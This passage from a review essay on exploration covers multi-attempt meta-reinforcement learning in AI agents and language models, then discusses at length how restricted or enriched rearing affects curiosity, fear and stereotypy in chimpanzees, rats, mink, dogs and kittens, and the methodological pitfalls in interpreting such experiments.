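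The main evidence that AdA explores is its score on the last attempt. The researchers also describe recordings in which AdA tried different combinations of objects, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. Norman and Clune point out that AdA always seemed to maximise reward in the current attempt, so it might struggle when exploring means giving up some of that reward.

### Language models that get another try

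Developers of language-model agents have started to train them in the same way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after each failure. Success on a later attempt also counted towards the earlier ones. The comparison model trained on the same number of attempts, but each attempt was treated separately.

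In *MineSweeper*, a puzzle with hidden mines, the multi-attempt model solved 44.1% of boards on its first try, while the comparison model solved 52.0%. Within three tries, the multi-attempt model solved 74.4% and the comparison model 55.1%. This is consistent with the multi-attempt model trading some early success for information. But it also did better within three tries in *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle with no hidden information, solving 55.9% against 44.1%. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than uncovering hidden facts, such as correcting a bad plan.

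Jiang and colleagues also measured the variety in the models' action sequences. Ordinary training reduced it, much as in the entropy collapse described earlier, and multi-attempt training preserved more of it. The untrained model had the most variety but succeeded least, so variety alone doesn't show whether a model is exploring or acting aimlessly.

Most studies of how varied training environments affect language models report only success rates. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents trained in a narrow set of fixed environments often collapse when the rules change, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such agents may learn surface patterns. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training in one domain often lowered success in others, which supports this concern. *A Practitioner's Guide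 to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on increasingly varied mixtures of tasks and found that skills carried over between environments. These findings don't show whether the agents explored more or simply knew more.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering that in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including *Wordle* and *Blackjack*, with three episodes per game and a reward for every success. They then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, neither of which it had seen in training. A comparison model trained on the same games, one episode at a time.

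| Measure | Untrained | Single-episode training | Three-episode training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a maze, third episode | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Success in *Mastermind*, third episode | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| New maze squares visited after one failure | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| New maze squares visited after two failures | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

Three-episode training produced the most exploration, but single-episode training accounts for about four fifths of the increase after one failure. The two kinds of training differed more in *Mastermind*, where only the model trained on repeated episodes improved on the untrained one. Repetition may have taught it to use what it found more than to explore further. The exploration counts are not fully comparable, because each model failed in a different set of mazes. Lin and colleagues used the same five training games throughout, so they could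 not test whether a wider variety would have made the model explore more.

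## What animals reared in restricted environments do later

Researchers have raised many animals, each in a single bare environment, and then tested how they respond to something new. Some of these animals cower from a small block of wood, while others investigate whatever they can reach, including things that frighten them. Many also repeat one movement over and over, such as rocking or pacing.

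The usual comparison group lives in enriched housing, with added objects, space or company, but "enriched" covers very different conditions. Mieske, Hobbiesiefken and colleagues note in *Bored at home?* (2022), a review of experiments on rats and mice, that some of what counted as enrichment 25 years ago, such as a cardboard tube, now only meets basic recommendations. A cage described as enriched in one experiment may therefore be similar to the bare cage in another.

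### Chimpanzees that hid from objects

*Patterns of Responsiveness in Chimpanzees Reared Through Infancy* (Menzel, 1964) describes 16 chimpanzees that researchers at the Yerkes laboratories in Florida took from their mothers on the first day of life. After about three weeks in an incubator, each lived in a lit grey cubicle, 48 by 36 by 24 inches, until it was 21 months old. Caretakers handled each animal for about ten minutes a day, and it saw only their arms, in mittens.

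Five of the chimpanzees had no other stimulation. Three could see but not touch patterns and objects, four could work switches and a lever for a limited time each day, and four had a neighbour of the same age on the other side of bars. For comparison, three wild-born infants lived together in a large cage, where they were handled often and had a variety of objects.

When the chimpanzees were about two years old, Menzel, Davenport and Rogers (1963) gave them a series of small objects. The table shows the share of possible time intervals in which each group grasped an object.

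| Rearing | Number of chimpanzees | Intervals with grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cubicle | 5 | 4.03% |
| Cubicle with things to look at | 3 | 2.33% |
| Cubicle with switches and a lever | 4 | 8.13% |
| Cubicle with a neighbour | 4 | 0.05% |
| Wild-born | 3 | 54.37% |

The extras roughly correspond to variety, control and company, and none of them came close to closing the gap with the wild-born animals. The chimpanzees with a lever grasped objects most often of the 16, but they had an advantage only in situations that resembled their rearing conditions. Those with a neighbour were the most timid, even when the neighbour was there during the test. Menzel reports that the differences among the cubicle groups were statistically significant, but with three to five animals in each, their ranking is weak evidence. The lever still helped surprisingly little, given how much control over food and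 treats seemed to help the monkeys that Mineka and colleagues raised. Those monkeys lived in groups, and a few switches may not make up for the lack of surroundings that respond to most of what an animal does.

The cubicle-reared chimpanzees were evidently upset by what they saw, though someone who recorded only movement might have called them apathetic. A typical one startled when shown an object, then froze or began to rock, and often covered its eyes or turned its back. In extreme cases, chimpanzees fell flat when the object appeared and stayed there for the whole test, and some fell asleep while still whimpering or shivering. Most of the chimpanzees also screamed and went rigid, or collapsed, when a stranger tried to touch them. A hand or cloth over the eyes quickly calmed them.

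When first put in an unfamiliar bare room, the wild-born chimpanzees ran about, screamed, beat on the walls and tried to open the door, while the cubicle-reared ones lay quietly, slept or repeated their habitual movements. One minute was enough to tell the two groups apart. With repeated tests, the wild-born chimpanzees became less active and the cubicle-reared ones more active. Most of the cubicle-reared animals eventually explored the room, but by then the wild-born ones were settling down to sleep. An early test and a late one could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which group explores more.

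Menzel found a similar progression with objects. A chimpanzee that got past freezing would lean over the object without touching it, jump back, and later tap it with a lip or the back of a wrist. Once it had grasped the object, its caution faded and it played vigorously. In a few cases it eventually lost interest. At two years old, most of the cubicle-reared animals got no further than the first steps. But once they were used to a dozen or so objects, they would grasp a completely new one within seconds. Menzel still doubted that they would ever become fully normal, but wrote that by the time the oldest were six, a pistol shot would frighten them less than a small block of wood had at age two.

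Fear seems to have suppressed an interest that the animals still had after being reared in cubicles. Anything that reduced their excessive arousal could bring out the missing behaviour, and a tranquilliser did so for one chimpanzee.

The chimpanzees' responses also depended heavily on an object's size. Using pieces of plywood of up to 251 square inches, Menzel could sometimes make a chimpanzee look bored, playful or terrified on successive one-minute trials by changing only the size of the piece. A piece that terrified a chimpanzee when placed inside the cage could make the animal play when placed just outside. A test with one object is therefore a poor guide to an animal's general interest in new things.

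Gene Sackett's experiments with rhesus monkeys had similar results to the early chimpanzee tests. Monkeys reared in isolation preferred simpler stimuli than monkeys with a richer early life did.

### Rats moved to barer cages

Animals that were not deprived in infancy can also explore less if they live in impoverished surroundings as adults. For *Enriched sensory experience in adulthood increases subsequent exploratory behaviour in the rat*, Inglis (1975) raised rats under identical conditions until they were three months old, then kept them for five weeks in either enriched or impoverished surroundings. In an unfamiliar Y-shaped maze, those from the enriched surroundings explored more, particularly early in the 15-minute test.

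*How Enrichment Affects Exploration Trade-Offs in Rats* (Franks, Champagne and Higgins, 2013) measured how much reward rats would give up to explore. The 60 female rats had lived in groups of four in enriched housing since weaning. They learned what happened in four arms of an eight-arm maze. One arm delivered a treat, and another turned off the overhead light for 30 seconds, which suits a nocturnal animal. Of the other two, one turned the light on and the other ran the food dispenser without releasing any food. In the tests, these two arms also set off a burst of white noise.

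Forty rats then moved to standard cages with no shelter, gnawing objects, treats or companions, while 20 stayed in their enriched cages. Two weeks later, all 60 rats returned to the maze. For the first four minutes, only the familiar arms were open. In the fifth minute, four unfamiliar arms opened, each between a rewarding arm and an unpleasant one.

The rats still living in enriched cages spent 35.67% of that last minute in the unfamiliar arms, compared with 23.59% for the rats in standard cages. The difference was only about seven seconds but statistically significant, and the enriched rats also gave up more time in the rewarding arms. Both groups were equally active and had collected similar rewards in the first four minutes, so differences in general activity or appetite for treats can't explain the result.

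Among the 40 rats in standard cages, those that drank more sugar water tended to explore more (r = 0.35). Franks and colleagues treat drinking little sugar water as a sign of anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, so the least exploratory rats may have been those that enjoyed rewards least. But the correlation accounts for only about an eighth of the variation, and the researchers could not measure how much each enriched rat drank because those rats shared cages. The rats in standard cages had also just lost their companions and a richer home, which may affect a rat differently from never having had them.

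### Restricted animals that explored more

Thompson and Heron (1954), in *The Effects of Early Restriction on Activity in Dogs*, found that Scottish terriers reared in restriction explored more than those with a freer upbringing.

The early evidence from rats is harder to use. *Some effects of free and restricted environmental rearing conditions upon adult behavior* (Woods, Ruckelshaus and Bowling, 1960) compared rats with free and restricted upbringings, but summaries of the paper disagree about the result. One research database summarizes it as showing that enrichment "enhances the exploratory drive". Other sources cite it, along with a 1961 sequel, as evidence that restricted rats explore more. The experiment shouldn't count for either side until someone settles the direction of the effect from the original data. Maze results are easy to confuse in this way because a rat that enters a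 blind alley may be exploring it or may have failed to learn the route.

Lever pressing is easier to interpret because the rat has to work to see something new. *Environmental enrichment decreases responding for visual novelty* (Cain, Green and Bardo, 2006) found that rats from barer housing pressed more for new sights than rats from enriched housing, so by this measure they are more eager for novelty.

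### Telling boredom from apathy and anhedonia

People often describe animals in bare cages as bored, apathetic or depressed, sometimes on the same evidence. Meagher and Mason cite two papers with a shared author that describe the same piglets, one as bored and the other as apathetic. The main evidence in both was that the piglets were less active and did fewer different things than piglets with enrichment.

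Meagher and Mason designed their mink experiment to distinguish boredom, apathy and anhedonia. They define boredom as a negative state caused by too little stimulation, which should make an animal more interested in stimuli of every kind. Apathy is a lack of interest in anything, while anhedonia should reduce interest in things the animal would normally enjoy. Mink in each state should therefore respond differently to unpleasant, neutral and rewarding stimuli.

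| State | Unpleasant stimuli | Neutral stimuli | Rewarding stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | High interest | High interest | High interest |
| Apathy | Low interest | Low interest | Low interest |
| Anhedonia | Normal interest | Low interest | Low interest |

The paper also says that anhedonia should lower interest only in rewards, which conflicts with its prediction of "low" interest in neutral stimuli. This conflict would need to be resolved if the mink had shown low interest in rewards, but they never showed low interest in anything.

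The experiment used 29 mink aged about ten months. For around seven months, 16 had lived in wire cages measuring 75 by 60 by 45 centimetres, each with a nest box. The other 13 had the same cage plus a tunnel to a second one, twice as wide, with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys, and they got new objects every month.

Over eight days, the researchers presented ten stimuli at the home cage for five minutes each:

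- The unpleasant ones were a puff of air, the silhouette of an eagle, a glove used for handling mink, and bobcat urine.
- The neutral ones were a plastic bottle, a maraca, peppermint scent and a scented candle.
- The rewarding ones were a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and the faeces of a female, which only males received.

The mink in bare cages touched the stimuli sooner, whatever the type (P = 0.003). They also spent longer facing the stimuli and longer touching them. When the researchers compared each type separately, these two differences were statistically significant only for the neutral stimuli, but the pattern was similar for the others. The mink in bare cages also ate more treats (P = 0.037).

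In this experiment, mink in bare cages faced the candle for an average of 185 seconds out of 300, and enriched mink for 85 (Meagher, Campbell and Mason, 2017, *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*). For the toothbrush, the averages were 275 and 272 seconds. Both groups found the toothbrush so attractive that there was little room for a difference between them.

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, so Meagher and Mason also applied a stricter threshold of P = 0.0043. The faster approach and the longer overall contact with stimuli (P = 0.0005) met this threshold, but the difference in treats did not. Some stimuli may also have been in the wrong category. Bobcat urine produced few signs of fear, and enriched mink spent less time touching the female's faeces than touching some of the unpleasant stimuli. When the researchers ignored the categories,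 the mink in bare cages still showed more interest on all three measures (P < 0.0001 for each).

Fear and hunger are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The two groups retreated, screamed and sprayed scent about equally often, and they ate similar amounts of their regular food. The three mink that had tests excluded because they were asleep were all in the enriched group, so the exclusions probably made the difference look smaller than it was.

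### Which mink results held up

Meagher, Campbell and Mason repeated the experiment with 20 male mink, mostly pairs of brothers, one in a bare cage and the other in an enriched one. The males in bare cages again spent longer touching the stimuli (P = 0.004), but this time they were no quicker to touch them and ate no more treats. Most of the males had just been through a ten-day mating period, and the researchers suspect that the excitement reduced any boredom.

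Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, tested how long the extra interest lasts. They kept 30 male mink for seven months in cages with only a ball and a shelf, then moved half of them to larger, enriched cages. A median of six days later, the mink that had moved spent less time touching the stimuli than before, but they were no slower to approach and no less keen on treats.

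Polanco and colleagues then pooled the data on all 79 mink from the three experiments. Only the time spent facing and touching stimuli was consistently lower in enriched housing. Approaching stimuli faster is therefore not a reliable sign of bare housing, although it was one of the strongest results in the original experiment.

Better housing reduced contact within days, so this kind of exploration seems to depend mainly on where the mink live now. The finding doesn't show that growing up in a poor environment makes a mink permanently more curious. The cubicle-reared chimpanzees, by contrast, still avoided objects after leaving their cubicles, and overcame this only with experience of many objects.

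### Inactive at home, curious in a test

Animals kept in bare housing tend to do less there. *Effects of environmental enrichment on behaviour, physiology and performance of pigs*, a review by Mkwanazi, Ncobela and colleagues (2018), reports that enrichment reduces inactivity and increases exploration in the pen, as Luo and colleagues also found. The review also notes that pigs quickly get used to objects such as chains and old tyres, so an enriched pen may not stay interesting unless somebody keeps replacing the objects.

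In *Evaluation of different types of enrichment*, Hobbiesiefken, Mieske and colleagues (2021) filmed 23 female mice at night after the mice had spent 16 weeks in either standard or enriched cages. The mice in standard cages spent more time sitting or lying motionless, even though their cages contained nesting material and a plastic house.

Animals that are passive in a restricted environment have not necessarily lost interest in their surroundings. In the original mink experiment, bare cages increased both the time that mink spent lying awake and their interest in new stimuli. Mieske and colleagues describe similar results in ferrets, which spent more time lying awake and had more contact with unpleasant and neutral stimuli when they went without a daily hour of play. An animal can be passive at home because nothing there is worth investigating, and still be eager to investigate something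 new.

Meagher and Mason's evidence linking lying awake to greater investigation is much weaker. For example, mink that lay awake more were quicker to touch the rewarding stimuli (P = 0.013), but none of the correlations with lying awake passed the stricter threshold of P = 0.002. Several appeared only among the enriched mink. In the second experiment, lying awake correlated strongly with contact, but again only among enriched mink, and mink in bare cages no longer spent more time lying awake than enriched mink did.

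Bare housing can make the same animals both less active and more curious, but in the pooled data from 79 mink, time spent lying awake was not significantly linked to investigation. In the experiment where some mink moved to better cages, lying awake even increased after the move.

### Repetitive movement

A caged animal may also develop stereotypic behaviour, or stereotypy, which means repeating much the same movements with no obvious purpose. A mink that paces back and forth is active, but it isn't seeking novelty, because each lap is like the one before.

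Some forms of stereotypy are easy to recognise. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues counted it when mice traced the same route at least three times, jumped repeatedly at the lid or circled while hanging from the bars. They also counted three seconds of chewing or sniffing at the bars, which could sometimes be ordinary investigation. Mice in standard cages showed more stereotypy and more inactivity, so a bare cage can increase both.

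Animals in enriched housing fairly consistently show less stereotypy. Of the 16 studies of stereotypy that Mieske and colleagues list, 12 found a reduction, four found no change and none found an increase. In the second mink experiment, pacing and similar movements made up 7.0% of observations in bare cages and 0.9% in enriched ones.

The cubicle-reared chimpanzees had more than 30 habitual movements between them, including swaying, thumb-sucking and eye-poking. In one test, each animal used an average of 4.1 of these. The wild-born chimpanzees paced and clasped their arms across their chests, but did not rock or sway. The cubicle-reared animals did little else while performing their habitual movements. Menzel rarely saw one perform such a movement and handle an object within the same 15 seconds.

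This could mean that the movements replace exploration, or that both depend on how upset the animal is. The chimpanzees rocked when an object terrified them, and also when they had played with one until they lost interest in it. Rocking can therefore accompany too much stimulation or too little, and an observer can't tell which from the rocking alone.

The mink experiments gave only weak support to the theory that animals use stereotypy to relieve boredom by stimulating themselves. In the original experiment, the mink that paced most spent less time investigating some of the stimuli, while repeated scratching at the cage walls wasn't linked to time spent investigating. None of the correlations with pacing remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the second experiment didn't reproduce them.

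When Polanco and colleagues moved mink to better cages, both stereotypy and investigation fell, but the mink whose stereotypy fell most were not the ones whose investigation fell most. The pooled data also showed no significant link between the two. At least in mink, they seem to be separate responses to the same kind of housing.

### What a count of 33 studies shows

Mieske and colleagues found 33 studies that measured some form of novelty-seeking in rats or mice. In their table, enrichment increased novelty-seeking in 22 studies and reduced it in 11. They conclude that enrichment has no clear effect on it.

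If each study were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the count is only weak evidence that enrichment increases novelty-seeking. The count also gives a small, unclear effect the same weight as a large one. The table lists four null results for stereotypy and four for depression-like behaviour, but none for novelty-seeking. Null results on novelty-seeking may have gone unpublished, or the classification may have hidden them.

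The studies also measured different things, which is a bigger problem. Many used an open field (an empty arena) or an elevated plus maze (two walled arms and two exposed ones). A rat that ventures into the open may be curious, but it may also be less anxious or simply more active. In the two studies that used lever pressing, enrichment reduced novelty-seeking, as it did in the experiment on visual novelty. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the choice of test affects the result.

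The evidence on anhedonia in rodents has a similar weakness. Of 23 studies of depression-like behaviour, 15 found less in enriched animals and four found more. Most of the 23 measured how soon an animal stops struggling in water. Only three offered sugar water, which is a more direct test of whether an animal still enjoys rewards. The results for awake inactivity were more consistent. Enrichment reduced it in all four studies that measured it.

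Meagher, Campbell and Mason suggest that results on exploration conflict partly because researchers test animals in different places. They point out that some studies that found more exploration in enriched animals tested them in unfamiliar places, where animals from bare cages might hold back because they are more anxious. But pigs from bare pens explored more than enriched pigs when researchers gave them new objects in their home pens for longer periods. Researchers also tested the mink in their home cages.

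This explanation fits the rats that Inglis tested in a new maze, but not all the other results. Menzel's chimpanzees adapted faster in their home cubicles, but each reacted to most objects in much the same way there as elsewhere. Franks and colleagues' rats already knew the maze, although its new arms might have held something unpleasant. In the experiment on pigs' housing before and after weaning, pigs from barren pens investigated a new object more often even in a test arena.

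How long an animal has lived in a bare environment may also matter. Meagher and Mason suggest that prolonged boredom might develop into apathy or depression. If so, an animal might investigate more than usual after some months in a bare cage but less than usual after some years. Testing this would require presenting the same range of stimuli to the same animals repeatedly over a long period, and the mink in Meagher and Mason's study had spent only about seven months in their cages.

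## Why the rearing experiments are hard to interpret

When rats from bare cages walk further through a new maze, they may be more curious, the maze may be newer to them, they may be frightened and looking for a way out, or they may never have been picked up before. Many rearing experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, though researchers have found ways to separate some of them.

### How new the test is to each animal

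Zimbardo and Montgomery raised the first problem in 1957, after testing rats in a simple Y-shaped maze. Some of the rats had lived in ordinary laboratory cages, and others in a large enclosure with company and much more to see and do. The researchers reasoned that a plain maze is newer to a caged rat than to one from the enclosure, so the caged rat might explore it more without being more curious.

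Suppose every rat explores each unfamiliar feature of a maze for ten seconds and ignores the familiar ones. If the maze has ten features, a rat that already knows two of them will explore for 80 seconds, and a rat that knows seven will explore for 30. Both rats follow the same rule, so the difference in time reflects only what they have encountered before.

The result that prompted this argument is less certain than the argument itself. Dell (1992) reviews rearing experiments in a doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Differential Maternal Environments Prior to Pregnancy on Future Offspring*, and describes the caged rats as exploring more. But according to a table in the thesis, only the caged females explored more, and the caged males explored less.

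Einon and Morgan (1976) argued against this explanation. They put rats in an arena with unfamiliar objects for half an hour. In the first three minutes, rats reared with other rats contacted more objects than rats reared alone. Between the 13th and 16th minutes, the isolated rats contacted more, and by the end the groups did not differ. If the isolated rats had simply found everything newer, they should have contacted more objects from the start. Einon and Morgan concluded that isolated rats are slower to lose interest in something that stays the same.

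That crossover may also explain why two experiments conflict. As Dell points out, isolated rats had more contact with objects than non-isolated rats in a 15-minute test, but less in a seven-minute test.

Relative novelty could still explain the result, because the objects may have been too new at first for the isolated rats. Dember and Earl proposed in 1957 that exploration increases as a situation differs more from what the animal knows, but only up to a point, after which it falls. This version can fit either result unless someone separately measures how new the situation is to each animal.

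Testing animals in a series of settings, from simple to complex, would help show whether restricted rearing makes them less curious. If restricted animals are just as curious, their exploration should peak at the same level as other animals', but in a simpler setting. If they are less curious, the peak should be lower. Menzel's plywood pieces, which differed only in size, came close to such a series.

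Another approach is to let each animal choose between a familiar place and a new one. Sahakian and colleagues (1977) tested rats in an arena with one new half. Isolated rats spent more time there than socially reared rats, although the two groups were about equally active. In the same year, Turpin gave rats two boxes with different stripes and found the reverse, with isolated rats spending more time in the familiar box. The first experiment used females and the second used males, and the apparatus also differed, so the choice test has not settled whether isolation makes rats seek novelty or avoid it.

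### The shock of coming out

An animal leaving a small, quiet enclosure meets space, noise and strangers at once. In *Experiential deprivation and later behavior*, Fuller (1967) proposed that the stress of emerging from isolation causes the problems researchers see in dogs afterwards.

Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural Effects of Differential Early Experience in the Dog*, summarise Fuller's earlier work with puppies that lived in partial isolation from 4 to 16 weeks of age. The puppies later had less intense social contact and handled objects less. Fuller's data suggested that the events around their emergence from isolation were critical and had set off a massive fear response. On this account, the dogs recover slowly because a rigid habit of avoidance fades gradually, not because they need time to learn what they missed.

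If Fuller is right, a gradual release should reduce the problems even when isolation lasts just as long. Recovery with practice fits this view. Beagles reared in restriction were poor at learning which place to choose, but after the correct place had switched many times, most made only one or two errors before adjusting. They evidently still had the ability to learn the task, but the repeated switches also trained them, so their recovery doesn't show that fear had been masking that ability.

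Fox and Stelzner's own experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two accounts. They kept six puppies in a quiet, darkened room for just one week and tested them straight afterwards, at five weeks of age. Four of the six could not find their way round a wire barrier to reach a person, and isolated puppies often crouched in fear when someone stood in the arena. The researchers then killed the puppies, so nobody could see whether the problems would have faded.

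Comparing short and long isolation would not be enough either, because longer isolation might also make the outside world more shocking. A better experiment would isolate all the animals for the same length of time, then release some suddenly and others gradually.

A milder remedy is to let animals enter the test arena when they choose. Wells (1975), in *The influence of early handling on the temporal sequence of activity*, calls this free exploration, as opposed to forced exploration, where the experimenter places the animal in the arena. Animals that hesitate at the door have less time to move about inside, so the two methods give different movement scores even for equally active animals.

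*Effects of Maternal Deprivation and Complex Housing on Rat Social Behavior* found that rats from complex housing approached unfamiliar objects and rats sooner, and attributed this to less anxiety about novelty. It recommends extra caution with novelty tests outside the home cage. The mink experiments avoided much of this problem by bringing the stimuli to the animals.

### Isolation removes several things at once

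In a typical rat experiment, the groups differ in company, space and objects all at once. Renner (1988), in *Learning During Exploration*, kept enriched rats in groups of 12 in a large cage and replaced about half of their objects every day. Each impoverished rat lived alone in a small hanging cage. Renner handled both groups equally, which removed one difference, but the effects of company, space and objects still can't be separated.

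Handling can strongly affect the results. In early experiments by Forgus and his colleagues, enriched rats moved more and seemed less fearful than rats from barer cages. But the researchers had handled only the enriched rats, and Ehrlich later found that handling alone increased exploration.

*"Isolation Stress" Revisited* (Holson, Scallet and colleagues, 1991) provides the clearest case. Rats reared alone in hanging metal cages showed profound fear in an open arena, in both their behaviour and stress hormones, but littermates reared alone in plastic cages did not. Caretakers picked up the rats in plastic cages twice a week to clean the cages. They never touched the rats in hanging cages, because waste fell through the floor. When the researchers also handled the hanging-cage rats twice a week, the fear disappeared completely.

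Both groups were equally alone, so isolation by itself had not caused the fear. The researchers also found no hormonal, chemical or anatomical signs of chronic stress in the hanging-cage rats. An experimenter who compared those rats only with group-housed rats would have attributed the fear to isolation, when it depended on the cleaning routine.

Experimenters can add back one missing element at a time, such as company, to learn which elements are enough to prevent a deficit. According to Dell, an hour a day with other rats during early life reduced some of the effects of isolation on how rats respond to objects. Such a result can't show that the other missing elements are irrelevant, because two different additions might each prevent the same deficit.

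### What yoked designs separate

Held and Hein (1963) studied vision with a yoked design like the one in Seligman and Maier's experiment with dogs. They reared kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when pairs of kittens went into a lit carousel. One kitten walked about, and its movements pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things.

The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop on one side and a deep-looking one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but the ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the sides apart. Since both kittens in a pair had seen the same surroundings, a lack of visual stimulation can't explain the difference.

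The passive kittens might have become inhibited or fearful. Hein and colleagues (1970) checked this by having each kitten walk with one eye open and be moved passively with the other open. The kittens passed the test when they used the eye that had been open while they walked, but failed when they used the other. General timidity would have affected their performance with both eyes, so it doesn't explain the difference.

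Attention was harder to rule out. Walk and colleagues (1988) gave passive kittens something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track, and these kittens did learn to judge depth. A kitten carried in a basket may therefore learn little because it has no reason to look. But when researchers repeated the comparison with a mobile robot, which can't get bored, its visual system also developed differently under active and passive movement.

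The carousel experiment tested perception rather than curiosity. *Control and Early Socioemotional Development* (Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux, 1986) came closer to testing motivation. In that study, the infant monkeys described earlier explored more if they had controlled their own treats.

Yoking matched the number of treats but not the monkeys' state when they received them. A monkey that has just worked a lever is awake and ready for its treat, while a yoked monkey may be asleep or busy. The monkeys may also differ in how much they move. *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) describes a later experiment in which some infant monkeys could earn treats with a lever for 12 weeks during their first six months of life. These monkeys pressed more than their yoked partners, so practice at acting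 on objects could have contributed to any later difference, along with the experience of control.

### Which cage counts as normal

Researchers usually describe the difference between animals in standard and enriched housing as an effect of enrichment. But if animals in standard cages explore for 20 seconds and enriched animals for 30, the result is equally consistent with enrichment adding ten seconds and with the standard cage removing ten.

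Experiments that compare three kinds of housing are more informative. Dell lists three such experiments, which measured how far rats moved in an open field after living in enriched cages, in standard group cages or alone (Fessler and Beatty, 1976; Studelska and Kemble, 1979; Rose and colleagues, 1985).

| Experiment | Enriched and isolated | Enriched and standard | Standard and isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
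| Fessler and Beatty | Isolated moved more | Standard moved more | No difference |
| Rose and colleagues | Isolated moved more | Standard moved more | No difference |
| Studelska and Kemble | Enriched moved more | Enriched moved more | Standard moved more |

In the first two experiments, rats kept with companions in standard cages behaved like isolated rats, moving just as much. Without this standard-cage group, the results might have seemed to show that isolation makes rats restless. In the third experiment, standard-cage rats fell between the isolated and enriched groups, so both isolation and enrichment made a difference.

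A third group, reared in standard cages, shows where that condition falls between the other two, but not how rats would develop in the wild. Wild conditions aren't a simple baseline either. Daly argued in 1973 that the natural surroundings of very young rats may count as impoverished, so a bare cage could be closer to normal for a pup than one full of toys.

The choice of baseline can affect experiments on other subjects too. *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice* warns that isolation can cause lasting changes in mice. A drug that seems to improve the behaviour of isolated mice may be counteracting the effects of isolation, and might do nothing for mice that live in groups.

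### What movement in an arena measures

The open field is one of the most common tests of exploration, and the usual score is the number of floor lines an animal crosses. Dell found 19 comparisons of enriched and isolated rats on this measure. Isolated rats moved more in ten, enriched rats moved more in six, and three showed no difference. Sorting the experiments by the rats' age, sex and strain, or by the size and lighting of the arena, did not produce a clear pattern.

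The same score can reflect different states. Renner cites considerable evidence that rats in an open field may be trying to escape. Wells describes work by Candland in which some rats cowered on one square while others raced about, though both groups left many droppings, a common sign of fear. In other research, activity was associated with fear on the first day of testing and with a lack of fear on later days. A single short test could therefore make the more frightened group look more exploratory.

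Fearful rats can also prefer what is new. Russell found that rats that defecated a lot entered fewer arms of a maze, but tended to choose the new arm at their first opportunity. An experimenter who counted only the arms entered might conclude that these rats had little interest in novelty.

A difference between rearing groups can appear in one arena but not in another. In *Prolonged Social Isolation, Started Early in Life, Impairs Cognitive Abilities in Rats*, isolated rats moved more than others in a large white arena under bright light, but not in a small one under mild light.

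An animal's movement is easier to interpret when researchers also record what it does as it moves. Fox and Stelzner timed three kinds of behaviour in their puppies during the first five minutes in an arena with a cloth and a toy. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rearing | Extra handling | One week of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching or playing with the cloth or toy | 115 | 91 | 80 |
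| Examining the arena | 152 | 187 | 169 |
| Sitting or pacing without attending to anything | 33 | 22 | 51 |

The isolated puppies spent less time with the objects than ordinary puppies did, but more time examining the arena, so whether they explored less depends on which row is used to measure exploration. The last row combines sitting still with pacing, which an experimenter studying passivity would want to measure separately.

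Renner and Rosenzweig (1986) found that movement and investigation can vary independently in rats. Adolescent rats from enriched cages handled objects in more complex ways than littermates from impoverished cages, but they did not move around more or spend more time in contact with the objects.

In his later experiment, Renner tested whether such differences have consequences. He let 16 adult rats explore an arena on two nights. A hole in the top of a large box there led to a hidden escape route. On the first night, enriched and impoverished rats moved about the same amount, but the enriched rats investigated the box more. On the third night, he chased them with a radio-controlled car. All eight enriched rats escaped within three minutes, but only two of the eight impoverished rats did.

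Rats that had investigated the box more tended to escape sooner (r = −0.795). But this correlation pools two groups that differed on both measures, so it could be strong even if investigating the box made no difference within either group. Enriched rats also escaped faster in a second experiment, where they had only three minutes in the arena before the chase, so better exploration on earlier nights can't fully explain their faster escapes. An experimenter who counted only movement would have missed the difference in exploration.

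### Counting animals that are not independent

Many rearing experiments are small, and some have fewer independent data points than animals. Mineka and colleagues studied 20 monkeys housed in five groups of four, and two of those groups had control over their treats. Monkeys that grow up together influence one another, so one bold or nervous animal can affect the whole group's scores.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent animals as

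n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where N is the number of animals, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 monkeys provide as much information as eight independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as five. With only five groups, even a perfect result is weak evidence. There are ten ways to pick two groups from five, so the two groups with control would be the most exploratory by chance one time in ten.

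Cage mates can also affect one another during testing. Holson and colleagues housed some rats in threes, and the first rat tested from each cage froze and defecated about as much as the fearful isolated rats. Those tested later did not, probably because they could smell a familiar companion in the arena. The average for socially reared rats therefore depended partly on the order of testing. Isolated rats have no cage mates to smell, so part of the apparent effect of rearing could come from the test.

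Littermates raise the same issue because they share parents and early care. *Long-term social isolation stress exacerbates sex-specific neurodegeneration markers in a natural model* describes assigning each litter of degus, a South American rodent, to a single rearing condition. This prevents parents from treating differently reared pups unequally, but researchers should then count litters, not individual pups. Researchers can also compare siblings by splitting each litter between conditions after weaning, as Renner and Rosenzweig did with their rats.

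Observers who know an animal's history may also see what they expect to see. Renner gave the rats code numbers, and the people who scored the videotapes didn't know which group each rat was in. Blind scoring is especially useful for judgments such as whether a puppy is examining a wall or just standing near it.

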